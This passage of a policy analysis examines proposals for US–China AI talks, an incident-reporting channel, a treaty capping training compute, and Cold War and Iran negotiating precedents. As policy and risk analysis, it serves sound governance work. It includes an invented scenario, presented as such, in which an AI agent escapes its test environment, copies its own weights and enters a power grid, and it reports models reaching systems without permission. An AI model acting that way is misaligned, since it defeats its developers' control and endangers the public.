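MacCarthy and Schonander cite other specialists who want the talks to achieve more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, favours agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo proposes a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as cyber operations and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that red lines might come later, after a period of building trust. But an exchange without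 obligations gives neither government much reason to reveal its worst failures. It also leaves out export controls, which Beijing's delegation wanted to discuss in Geneva.

Singer (2026) argues for a narrower agenda in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank. He would confine the talks to extreme risks that threaten both countries, because a criminal could use a model built in either one to attack targets anywhere. He thinks the prospects have improved since 2024 because China now takes these risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for them, and a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic said its results were similar to his company's.

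Singer would start with testing, including how to organise "red teams", which deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He would not share techniques for extracting sensitive data from models, or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. He also rejects any deal that trades chips for safety promises.

That boundary would be difficult to maintain, because an attacker could use a detailed account of how testers got dangerous help from a model to get the same help. Singer wants AI companies to advise on what is safe to share, but recognises that they have their own interests. A more basic limitation is that both the Brookings and Carnegie proposals would let developers keep building more powerful systems, and neither would oblige a government to act if a test revealed a danger.

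### A verified halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group, thinks the main danger is the continued development of AI itself. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out its draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that AI far more capable than people could escape human control and cause human extinction, and they argue that even a 10 per cent chance of this is unacceptable. Neither the United States nor China can remove the danger by stopping alone. If the United States paused, they estimate, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

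The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller runs would need no permission. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, used about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, four times the proposed maximum.

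The United States and China would be the first members of a council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of a technical body under the council. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

Numerical limits on training would avoid one weakness of the biological weapons ban, which permits some work with dangerous agents for peaceful or protective purposes, so proving a violation can require proving intent. Even after Meselson accepted that the Sverdlovsk anthrax had come from a military site, he thought the amount released was small enough to be consistent with defensive research. MIRI's draft would not require proof of intent, because any unauthorised training above its limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence.

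But the limits on computation would soon weaken. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the calculations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would need less than 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and a developer could train it without asking permission. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient methods. This makes the limits last longer, but it brings back the harder problem of checking what scientists are working on.

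Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal also has serious drawbacks. It would give up useful AI capabilities, end the American lead, hurt industry and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. There would still be a danger of a country openly quitting the agreement, and they propose responding with sanctions and, if necessary, stronger action to disrupt its AI work. They also concede that the political will does not yet exist.

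### Starting small or aiming high

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose a long-term, staged plan that starts with confidence-building and transparency. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, would start similarly, with regular exchanges between experts, but unlike Scher and colleagues, they do not want the talks to aim at a binding treaty.

Small deals could give officials working contacts and practice in keeping modest promises. There is little evidence so far that such deals lead to limits on AI, and the Geneva talks did not even lead to a second round under Biden. A binding limit would address the race directly, but negotiators would have to solve verification, approval and definitions at the same time.

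The choice depends largely on whether stricter commitments become easier with time. MacCarthy and Schonander expect repeated contact to build the trust that those commitments need. Scher and colleagues warn that chips will spread more widely during a delay, making a limit harder to monitor. Both could be right. Governments would then become more willing to accept inspections, but the inspections would be less likely to find violations.

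For officials who need a result soon, the incident channel is the best of the four choices. It needs written rules but no inspectors and probably no legislative vote, and even R Street supports crisis channels. The channel would not slow the development of more dangerous systems, so governments that want to keep a binding limit possible would have to start work on ways to verify one while the smaller talks continue.

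## Assigning the work and writing the operating rules

Officials in each country have to write the rules for the incident channel and then run it. In both countries, the ability to test an advanced AI model and the official power to act on the results mostly belong to different people. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from June 2026, calls this the "expertise-authority gap." The analysis treats mistrust as fundamental but argues that the gap explains why talks can fail even when both leaders want them to succeed.

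Asia Society says the Geneva talks ended mainly because generalist diplomats and White House aides staffed them. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the American team as technical, so that explanation is open to dispute. Neither account describes a delegation with both technical knowledge and authority over the agencies concerned.

### Who does what

The table shows the main agencies by function, with China's as they stood in June 2026.

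| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the Commerce Department; Energy Department for nuclear and radiological risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes, loosely joined in the China AI Safety and Development Association |
| Judging security threats | National Security Agency (NSA); Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA); National Cyber Director | Ministries of State Security and Public Security; the military |
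| Controlling release | No agency with licensing power | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), through registration and security assessments |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department | National Development and Reform Commission; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| Diplomacy | Treasury, which leads the talks; State Department | Foreign ministry; commerce ministry |
| Political decision | The president, advised by a task force | Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee |

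The testing bodies are poorly matched. CAISI is a government office that tests models under voluntary agreements with the leading American developers. The Chinese association is a network that does no testing itself, although several of its members run tests. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist, which would make its presence at the talks awkward. The CAC has real power over public AI services, but it built that power around online content and data security.

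The American side has changed a good deal since June. CAISSI, then called CAISI, had already lost one director within days of his appointment in April. His replacement resigned after a few months, according to Associated Press' *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its test results, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. That might bring the experts closer to the people who make decisions, but it would also give Chinese officials more reason to dismiss the centre's findings as political.

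Trump has also created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. Clayton therefore coordinates AI policy at home while Bessent leads the talks with Beijing. A reporting threshold that Bessent negotiated would need support from agencies he does not control.

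The rules for testing American models are not public either. An executive order of 2 June directed agencies to write a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to their most capable models. The White House finished the framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters for the talks because Chinese researchers have argued that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it.

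On the Chinese side, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who chaired the September round with Bessent, is responsible for trade negotiations and finance. Asia Society notes that the commerce and foreign ministries can attend talks but cannot direct the military, the security services or the economic planners. An AI safety framework that China's cybersecurity standards committee updated in September 2025 could help with drafting. It grades risks and covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI.

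### Binding companies first

A government can warn its rival only about accidents it knows of, and private companies build and run most advanced models. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, describe a "detection asymmetry" in which developers see the early signs of most incidents but have the least institutional incentive to report them. An American promise to notify Beijing within hours would mean little unless American companies had to notify Washington sooner. A limit on training would have the same weakness if companies were free to ignore it.

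Trump signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. It is the closest thing the United States has to a national rulebook for these companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls on models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor to assess them, and a board committee to receive the reports and ensure problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

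The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, more than nine weeks after the signing. Under the White House deadlines quoted by CNA (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet. The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they are due to have any standards to audit. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that no date is set for the auditors to finish. Two rival governments are likely to need longer to agree on dates than the more than nine weeks that a president and six friendly companies needed.

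None of the four layers requires a company to tell the government about an accident. In guidance published on 16 October, NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISSI, joined the NSA and CISA in asking developers to share such information voluntarily. The task force's charter proposes examining whether to make reports of security breaches and hacking compulsory, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The June order rules out mandatory licensing under its testing framework. A House bill introduced on 10 November would make developers open their most powerful models to NSA review before release, but it is still in committee, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. For now, Washington could promise Beijing little more than to pass on what companies disclose voluntarily or must report under existing laws, such as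 those on cyber incidents.

### Drafting the incident channel

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after a warning. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, have published two outlines that help fill these gaps. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, propose a narrow, voluntary line between civilian agencies. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body, modelled on the two militaries' maritime safety talks, to agree definitions, write notification procedures and review incidents afterwards.

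The first rule has to define an incident. Karson and Koh would define it as a distinct event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and demands an urgent, large-scale response. The American agencies' October guidance uses a different test, which the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. A "control incident" happens when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, takes significant "uninstructed" actions that breach its operator's limits. If an attacker tricks the agent with hidden commands, the agencies count its actions as instructed.

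An event can meet one definition but not the other. If an attacker hijacked an agent and used it to shut down a hospital, the event would meet the IAPS definition but would not be a control incident. If an agent escaped its test environment and did no damage, the event could be a control incident but would not meet the IAPS definition.

The next rule sets the threshold for a call. Gomez and colleagues offer eight criteria, applied in order, that sort incidents into three groups: escalate (governments must coordinate), alert (they should share information), and discard. Three events lead straight to escalation, before anyone confirms harm: AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the removal of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from its developer's control; and a developer's loss of control over a model. Gomez and Machado, in *When should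 an AI incident trigger an international response?*, explain that in these cases there is little time to intervene and nobody can see the whole path from cause to harm. The idea comes from global health rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

Thresholds based on harm would often trigger warnings too late. Gomez and colleagues report that California's AI safety law sets some of its thresholds at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Even the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident under the law only if it results in death, injury or property damage.

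Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to ten publicly reported incidents and classified five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. They relied on their own judgement and accept that other assessors might decide differently. For example, they escalated a wave of sexualised deepfakes and a pattern of psychological harm among chatbot users because they judged the combined harm to be severe, although neither case reached the "severe" level in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions. Two governments using the same scale could easily reach different scores.

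It is harder to decide whether the channel should cover deliberate attacks by states. Karson and Koh's IAPS rule would send incidents clearly attributed to a state to other channels. Gomez and colleagues ignore intent, because officials can rarely establish it in the first hours. One of their test cases was a spying campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's coding tool against infrastructure in several countries. They would escalate it, while the IAPS rule would exclude it. For Washington and Beijing, the IAPS exclusion is more realistic, since neither will report its own attacks to the other. But the agreement should let a government exclude only its own deliberate acts. If the receiving side could exclude any event it suspected was an attack, the channel would fail in the cases most likely to cause a crisis.

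Someone must then decide whether an event meets the threshold. Karson and Koh suggest the State Department with CAISSI's support, and the Chinese foreign ministry with the CAC. The State Department has experience of this kind of work because it already runs the American end of a nuclear risk reduction centre. But the Treasury and China's trade negotiators run the dialogue, and a tariff dispute could more easily disrupt an incident line housed there. Moving the line to the diplomats would give it less access to Trump, since Bessent is close to him.

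The operating rules need a deadline for the first notification and a defined starting point for that deadline. The Defense Telephone Link, an existing military line, requires 48 hours' notice to arrange a call, which is far too slow for software that can spread in minutes. A draft might require the first notification within six hours. The drafters would have to specify whether the six hours start when the company notices the problem, when it tells its government, or when officials confirm the problem.

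Karson and Koh would limit notices to technical facts, leaving out intelligence and arguments about blame. A first notice could state what the system did, when, which networks it reached and whether anyone had stopped it. Secrecy would still cause difficulties. The June order classifies the test for identifying the most dangerous American models, so officials might be unable to tell Beijing why a particular model worried them.

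The line also needs someone who will answer. Calls to Beijing went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001. Karson and Koh report that the Defense Telephone Link also went unused during the crises over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and a Chinese balloon in 2023. They want regular non-emergency exchanges to keep the new line in use. A draft could add a monthly test call and a duty to acknowledge any notice within an hour, whatever the state of relations.

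After the call, Godek and Elmgren would have the two sides consult and review what happened. A draft could require daily updates until the incident is contained and a joint review within 30 days. It should also state that a notice is not an admission of liability, because otherwise company lawyers will advise saying nothing. Aviation investigators similarly examine near-misses without assigning blame.

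### An invented incident

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent. The agent gets out of its test environment, copies its own weights to a rented server in Singapore, and from there enters the control network of a power company in Guangdong. A substation shuts down for 40 minutes, but nobody is hurt. The company regains control after three hours and informs its government 20 hours later.

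Parts of this have already happened. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during a training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Infosecurity Magazine reports four cases in which Anthropic's models reached other organisations' systems without permission.

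Under the eight criteria, the two governments could read the Guangdong incident as follows.

| Criterion | Washington's possible reading | Beijing's possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause it? | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Is it outside the scope, for example because it is military? | No, this was a civilian test | Perhaps, if the company also works for the US military |
| 3. Is there an immediate trigger? | No, the company recovered control and nobody stole the weights | Yes, the company lost control and a copy left its servers |
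| 4. Is it part of a pattern? | No, the fault was new | Yes, American agents keep escaping from tests |
| 5. How severe is the harm? | Minor: a short outage with no injuries | Severe: an intrusion into the power grid |
| 6. Does containing it need other countries? | No, the company deleted the copy | Yes, further copies may exist |
| 7. Is there irreversible harm across borders? | No | Yes, if anyone else copied the weights |
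| 8. Was it a near-miss that exposed a wider flaw? | Yes | Yes |

Washington would end up issuing an alert, while Beijing would escalate. Beijing's reading of criterion 3 is better, because the criterion makes loss of control a trigger whether or not harm follows. The drafters could settle this by defining loss of control as any period in which the developer cannot stop the system on command.

The six-hour deadline would also cause trouble if it ran from when the company informed its government. Washington could obey the rule and still call Beijing 29 hours after the escape. By then Chinese engineers would probably have traced the intrusion to an American model, and their government would have had a day to decide that it was an attack. Starting the six hours when the company first notices the escape would prevent this, but only if American law required companies to report quickly.

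The hardest question would be whether anyone instructed the agent, because the best evidence would be in the company's own logs. Asia Society notes that close cooperation between Washington and the leading developers reinforces a Chinese perception that the developers are becoming part of the American security state. China would therefore give little weight to an assurance from Washington without evidence. Requiring companies to hand over selected logs would help, though they would object that logs reveal how their models work.

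The rules should also let either government open the line with a question. If a criminal in a third country used a freely downloadable Chinese model to attack an American hospital, the model's developer might never know, and Beijing would have nothing to report.

### What "major" and "involved" could mean

The criteria for incidents don't help with the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. Gomez and colleagues apply existing legal exclusions at criterion 2, and one of the three cases they discarded involved military targeting. Negotiators would have to write separate definitions for the phrases Bessent used.

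"Major military action" could refer to the type of weapon, the expected effect or the stage of the fighting. The table shows what each meaning would cover.

| Decision | Nuclear weapons only | Likely to kill many people or cut off essential services | First strike of a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching a nuclear missile | Covered | Covered | Only if it opens the fighting |
| Sinking a warship at the start of a conflict | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
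| Cutting off a city's electricity by cyberattack | Not covered | Covered | Only if it opens the fighting |
| Drones choosing individual targets in the third week of a war | Not covered | Unclear: each strike is small, but the total may not be | Not covered |
| A ship's automatic defences shooting down a missile | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The nuclear meaning would add almost nothing to the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima. The first-strike meaning fits Bessent's narrowest wording, which was about launching an operation, but would leave the rest of a war unrestricted. A rule based on effects covers the most dangerous decisions, but it needs a number for "many" and a way to count small attacks together.

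Human involvement also has at least three plausible meanings. A person might approve every target, supervise the system with the power to stop it, or only order the mission. Approving every target for a swarm of attack drones would require a constant radio link to an operator, which an enemy could jam. If supervision is enough, one officer might be watching hundreds of drones. If ordering the mission is enough, an officer who launched the swarm in the morning would have met the requirement for everything it did that day.

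A military can comply with even the strictest wording on human involvement without exercising much judgement. If software proposes a list of targets and an officer approves each one in a few seconds, a human has been involved in every decision. A useful text would specify what information the officer must see and require that the officer be free to refuse.

Rules on accountability would not by themselves fulfil the Shenzhen understanding, because a commander can be answerable for a strike that no person approved. According to Fudan University, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 places responsibility for the use of AI within the military and intelligence chains of command. Frudd describes two Senate bills, neither of which has passed, that aim to preserve human accountability and judgement in military AI.

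Combining the loosest meanings would permit nearly any weapon if an officer had ordered the campaign. The strictest wording, if it covered every use of force, would ban automatic missile defences that must fire within seconds. The most promising draft would probably use the effects-based meaning, require a named officer to approve each operation it covers, and exempt defence against incoming missiles. Both militaries would still have to accept it, and the Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomous weapons.

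### Shared words with different meanings

Officials under pressure to produce a text may choose a phrase that each side can interpret in its own way. The United States and China did this in May 2026, when both described their aim as a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu compares their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*. In Washington, "strategic stability" often means reducing risks between rival powers, and the White House presented the phrase alongside trade deals. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, tied it to respect for China's "core interests", limits on competition and the three joint communiqués on which the relationship formally rests. Beijing also called Taiwan the most important issue between the countries, while the White House fact sheet did not mention it.

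The ambiguity helped both leaders announce a success and does little harm in a press statement, but it could do a lot of harm in the opening lines of an incident agreement. Beijing might argue that American arms sales to Taiwan had damaged the strategic stability on which the agreement rested, and stop answering calls. China has already cut military contacts over Taiwan. The drafters would do better to leave the phrase out, or to state that the duty to answer does not depend on other disputes.

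The terms "human control" and "serious incident" could cause the same kind of trouble. To find out before signing, the delegations could separately work through the same ten or so hypothetical cases and then compare answers. Where the answers differ, the definition needs more work, even if both sides are content with its wording.

### Signs that drafting has stalled

Several gaps suggest that officials have not started writing rules, or have stopped.

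- **No named office.** Neither government has said publicly who will send or receive warnings.
- **No threshold.** Neither has published a list of reportable events or an example of one.
- **No date.** The September statements gave a month for the next round of talks but no deadline for opening the channel.
- **No technical meetings.** Ministers describe the channel in interviews, but neither side has announced a working group to draft its procedures.
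- **No domestic rule.** American companies still have no general duty to tell the federal government about the incidents it would be expected to report.

Governments often draft in private, so none of these gaps proves that work has stopped. They become stronger evidence of that as time passes, particularly if governments repeat the September wording at further summits. The last gap, the lack of a legal duty on companies, is the easiest for outsiders to check because such a duty would have to be published. The task force's report, due by mid-February 2027, should show whether the administration intends to create one.

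## Deciding what to settle first

The United States and China announced their incident channel first and left its operating rules for later. They could instead have settled the details privately before announcing anything, or signed an interim agreement on part of the subject and negotiated the rest while that agreement was in effect.

| Order | What speaks for it | How it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
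| Announce a framework, then draft | Leaders can make trades that officials cannot, and a public promise makes it embarrassing to give up | Each side fills the gaps its own way, and drafting reopens the bargain | Vladivostok, 1974 |
| Settle the details, then announce | Both governments describe the same text from the first day | Talks drift without a leader's attention, or a leak lets opponents organise early | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 |
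| Sign an interim agreement, then negotiate the rest | Some restraint starts at once, and each side sees how the other behaves | Tolerable temporary terms weaken the pressure to finish | Iran, 2013–2015 |

The Limited Test Ban Treaty shows how quickly countries can agree on a detailed text once its subject is narrow enough. Fearon (1998) recounts in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that Washington and Moscow had bargained for six years over a complete ban on nuclear tests. They disagreed mainly about how many on-site inspections the Soviet Union would allow and how inspectors would carry them out. In July 1963 they turned to a ban that left out underground tests and needed no inspectors. With Britain, they agreed on the wording in under two weeks, signed the treaty on 5 August and brought it into force on 10 October. The narrower scope probably mattered more than the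 order in which issues were settled, since each country could detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside its territory.

Private talks on details can also stall. In November 1972 American and Soviet delegations began negotiating a permanent successor to that year's interim agreement on nuclear missiles. Two years later they still disagreed about which weapons to count, and their leaders had to break the deadlock.

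### Why a lasting deal takes longer to agree

James Fearon, a political scientist, offers a general reason why governments hold out even when both would gain from a deal. He divides cooperation into two problems, first choosing one of several possible deals and then stopping each other from cheating on it. Both governments prefer any of the deals to none, but each has a different favourite.

1. No government bargains seriously over a deal that it expects the other side to break. It may refuse to talk, discuss how to improve monitoring, or sign a vague framework for political reasons.
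2. Better monitoring makes more deals enforceable, because a cheat has less time to profit before the other side responds. So does a longer future, because a cheat then has more cooperation to lose.
3. Once several deals are enforceable, the choice between them matters. Whoever wins the better terms keeps the advantage for as long as the deal lasts.
4. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for the other to give in, although both lose the benefits of cooperation while they wait.
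5. The longer the deal will last, the more the better terms are worth compared with the cost of waiting, so both sides hold out longer.

Enforcement thus helps and hurts. It makes a deal worth having, and that gives governments something to fight over.

Fearon models the waiting as a contest between two governments and two possible deals. Let *d* be the yearly advantage of getting the better deal, *r* the rate at which governments discount the future, and *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> what each loses every year without an agreement. He sets the yearly benefits of cooperation, added across both governments, at 1. The prize for holding out is then *d*/*r*, and the average wait, if the two do not settle at once, is

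*d* / (*r* × (1 + *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> − *d*)).

In his example, *d* is 1, each government loses 5 a year without a deal, and the discount rate is 10 per cent. These values give an average wait of one year and about a 63 per cent chance of agreement within that year. Changing one value at a time shows what drives the delay.

| Situation | Yearly loss without a deal, each side | Discount rate | Average wait |
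|---|---|---|---|
| Fearon's example | 5 | 10% | 1 year |
| Both governments care more about the future | 5 | 5% | 2 years |
| An interim agreement removes part of the loss | 2 | 10% | 2.5 years |

A temporary deal gives each side far less reason to hold out for better terms, because the winner enjoys them only briefly. At a 10 per cent discount rate, winning better terms for ever is worth ten times one year's advantage, while winning them for two years is worth only about 1.8 times.

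The last row of the table shows the drawback of an interim agreement, which may be quick to sign but slow to replace. When it works well, having no final agreement is less painful, so both sides can wait longer for the permanent terms.

A temporary deal lowers the stakes only if governments believe its terms will lapse. Fearon notes that earlier bargains create precedents, and negotiators tend to return to them. If Beijing expected a two-year limit on training to become the starting point for a permanent one, it would bargain over where to set the limit almost as hard as if the limit were permanent.

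The model has limits, most of which Fearon acknowledges. It allows only two deals, while real negotiators can compromise between them, and some models that allow compromise predict immediate agreement. The waits in the table are for the slowest outcome the model allows. Discount rates are hard to measure. Talks also drag on because the subject is complicated or leaders need time to win support at home.

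The history he cites supports the idea that negotiators save their concessions for the end. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the decisive concessions came in May 1967, shortly before the US president's negotiating authority expired. Deadlines that trade negotiators set for themselves did little to bring out final offers. The November date in the September 2026 statements on AI was this weaker kind of deadline, because nothing would lapse if the two governments missed it.

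A government that thinks it is ahead has a further reason to wait. In 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that Washington should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. American officials who believe in a lasting US lead in AI could make the same argument.

So far, the US–China record fits the first step of the argument better than the last. The two governments have not agreed on a way to verify a limit on AI development, and both have announced a framework with few details. But the framework may lack detail simply because neither wants a limit. A dispute over particular numbers or definitions would be a sign of real bargaining, because it would suggest that both expect the result to bind them.

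### Vladivostok and SALT II

President Gerald Ford and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev met near Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November 1974 and settled the main terms of a treaty that would last until the end of 1985. Each country could have 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, and up to 1,320 of its missiles could carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. According to an official history held by the Reagan Library, the Soviets also stopped insisting on counting American weapons based in Western Europe, which the delegations had not achieved in two years of work.

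The joint statement released by the White House (1974) left out the numbers, referring only to "a certain agreed aggregate number", and called the prospects of finishing the treaty in 1975 good. Ford expected technicians to resolve "the few remaining problems", according to the Gerald R. Ford Foundation's *Salt II Discussions with USSR*.

One of those problems appeared within days. On 29 November the Soviets delivered a draft aide-mémoire, a written record of what the leaders had agreed. Under the draft, every air-to-surface missile with a range above 600 kilometres would count against the total of 2,400. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal warned Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that the agreed provision had covered only ballistic missiles, which fly in a high arc. The Soviet wording also covered cruise missiles, which fly like small aircraft. The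 United States was developing one with a range of about 3,000 kilometres, and a bomber could carry 10 to 20. At 20 each, 120 bombers would have used up the whole American allowance.

Lodal urged Kissinger to challenge the wording, but the final version, which Kissinger handed to the Soviet ambassador on 10 December, still read "air-to-surface missiles" without the word "ballistic" (Office of the Historian, *Aide-Mémoire*).

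In the same memorandum, Lodal welcomed another ambiguity. The Soviet draft said "heavy bombers" where Moscow had previously said "strategic bombers", and he thought this would help Washington argue for counting a new Soviet aircraft, the Backfire. The final text did not define a heavy bomber. According to a negotiating history published by the Federation of American Scientists, cruise missiles and the Backfire became the two main disputes of the next four years. American officials had identified both disputes before the two governments settled the text, and had hoped an undefined term would help them win one.

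A change of president then reopened the framework. Jimmy Carter wanted deeper cuts and was, in a phrase the Office of the Historian's *Preface* quotes, "wiping the slate clean". In March 1977 his secretary of state offered Moscow a choice between large reductions and a version of the Vladivostok terms that postponed the cruise missile and Backfire questions. The Soviets rejected both as inconsistent with what they thought Ford had accepted. Moscow could treat a new proposal as a retreat from the framework, even though its terms were too vague to settle what had been promised.

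Negotiators at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks eventually divided SALT II into three parts, according to how long they could agree on each issue. A treaty would run through 1985, a shorter protocol would cover cruise missiles and mobile launchers until the end of 1981, and a statement of principles would guide later talks. This fits Fearon's argument about temporary terms, because neither side had to concede the cruise missile question for good. Carter and Brezhnev signed all three parts in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Settling the few remaining problems had taken almost four years and seven months.

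The SALT II treaty never entered into force. On 3 January 1980 the White House (1980) announced that Carter had asked the Senate to delay its consideration because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The treaty's protocol had a fixed end date, so its term of two and a half years kept running while the treaty waited. If an AI agreement has a temporary part, that part's term should start at entry into force, because a delay may otherwise use it up.

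Both governments nevertheless said they would follow the unratified treaty as long as the other did. President Ronald Reagan accused Moscow of violations in 1984 and 1985 but kept to this policy until May 1986, a few months after the treaty would have expired. The detailed text therefore had some practical value without ratification, because it gave each side specific numbers to follow and specific failures to complain about. The totals in the 1974 joint statement were unpublished, so no one outside the two governments could have used them this way.

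### Iran from interim plan to final text

The Iran talks combined an interim agreement with a framework. Iran and six powers, including the United States and China, adopted an interim plan on 24 November 2013. Under it, Iran froze or reduced parts of its nuclear programme and received limited relief from sanctions. The parties began carrying out the plan in January 2014, according to the Indian think tank IDSA. They extended the six-month plan repeatedly, so it was still running when they announced the framework for a final agreement in Lausanne, Switzerland, on 2 April 2015.

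The United States was unusually clear about what the framework announcement had not changed. The White House's summary, *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, set 30 June as the date for a final text, noted that important details of implementation were still open, and warned that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". On the same day, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Guidance Relating to the April 2, 2015 Announcement of Parameters* (2015) told businesses that the announcement lifted no sanctions. Only the limited relief under the interim plan was in force.

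Iran's account differed most on the timing of sanctions relief. In the American version, relief would come in phases, in return for verified steps by Iran. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said all the nuclear-related sanctions would end once the agreement took effect, and he dismissed the American version as "spin". MEMRI's *Debate In Iran Over Publication Of Iranian 'Fact Sheet' On Lausanne Talks* (2015) reports that an Iranian news agency published a rival fact sheet in Persian that day and attributed it to the foreign ministry.

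The two governments had partly planned to describe the agreement differently. According to Gulf News' *Outline of Iran nuclear agreement sound different from both sides*, an American official said that Washington had not shown the Iranians its fact sheet, and that both sides had understood their narratives would differ without contradicting each other. The arrangement broke down almost immediately. But Zarif's complaints did not concern the nuclear provisions, which suggests that the disagreement was narrower than the headlines implied. Hibbs (2015), in *Same Framework Agreement Fact Sheet for the United States and Iran?*, cautioned at the time that the American fact sheet might not match Iran's understanding.

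Publishing only one side's gains also caused the other side trouble at home. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told The Christian Science Monitor that Iranian hardliners were reading about what Iran had given up but little about what it would receive (*US, Iran at odds over sanctions relief*). A joint summary might have prevented this, but it would have forced the negotiators to settle the sanctions question before they were ready.

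They settled it in the final text of 14 July 2015, two weeks after the deadline. The main economic sanctions would end together, as Iran wanted, but only, as Washington wanted, after international inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken its main nuclear steps. The inspectors confirmed this on 16 January 2016, after Congress had reviewed the agreement. The final text was a political commitment rather than a treaty, and Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018.

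The interim plan weakened the pressure to finish, since it lasted about 20 months instead of the planned six. But it left the most damaging sanctions in place, so Iran still lost a great deal without a final agreement. The other powers had stopped the growth of the most worrying nuclear work without giving up their main source of pressure. An interim deal on AI would need a similar balance. If Washington lifted its chip controls in return for a temporary Chinese promise about testing, Beijing would have little left to gain from a permanent agreement.

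### An agreement between partners

Mistrust between rivals explains part of these delays, but friendly governments also face them when they announce a deal before settling its terms. In Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, announced plans for a vast AI campus and a framework for cooperation on AI. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year.

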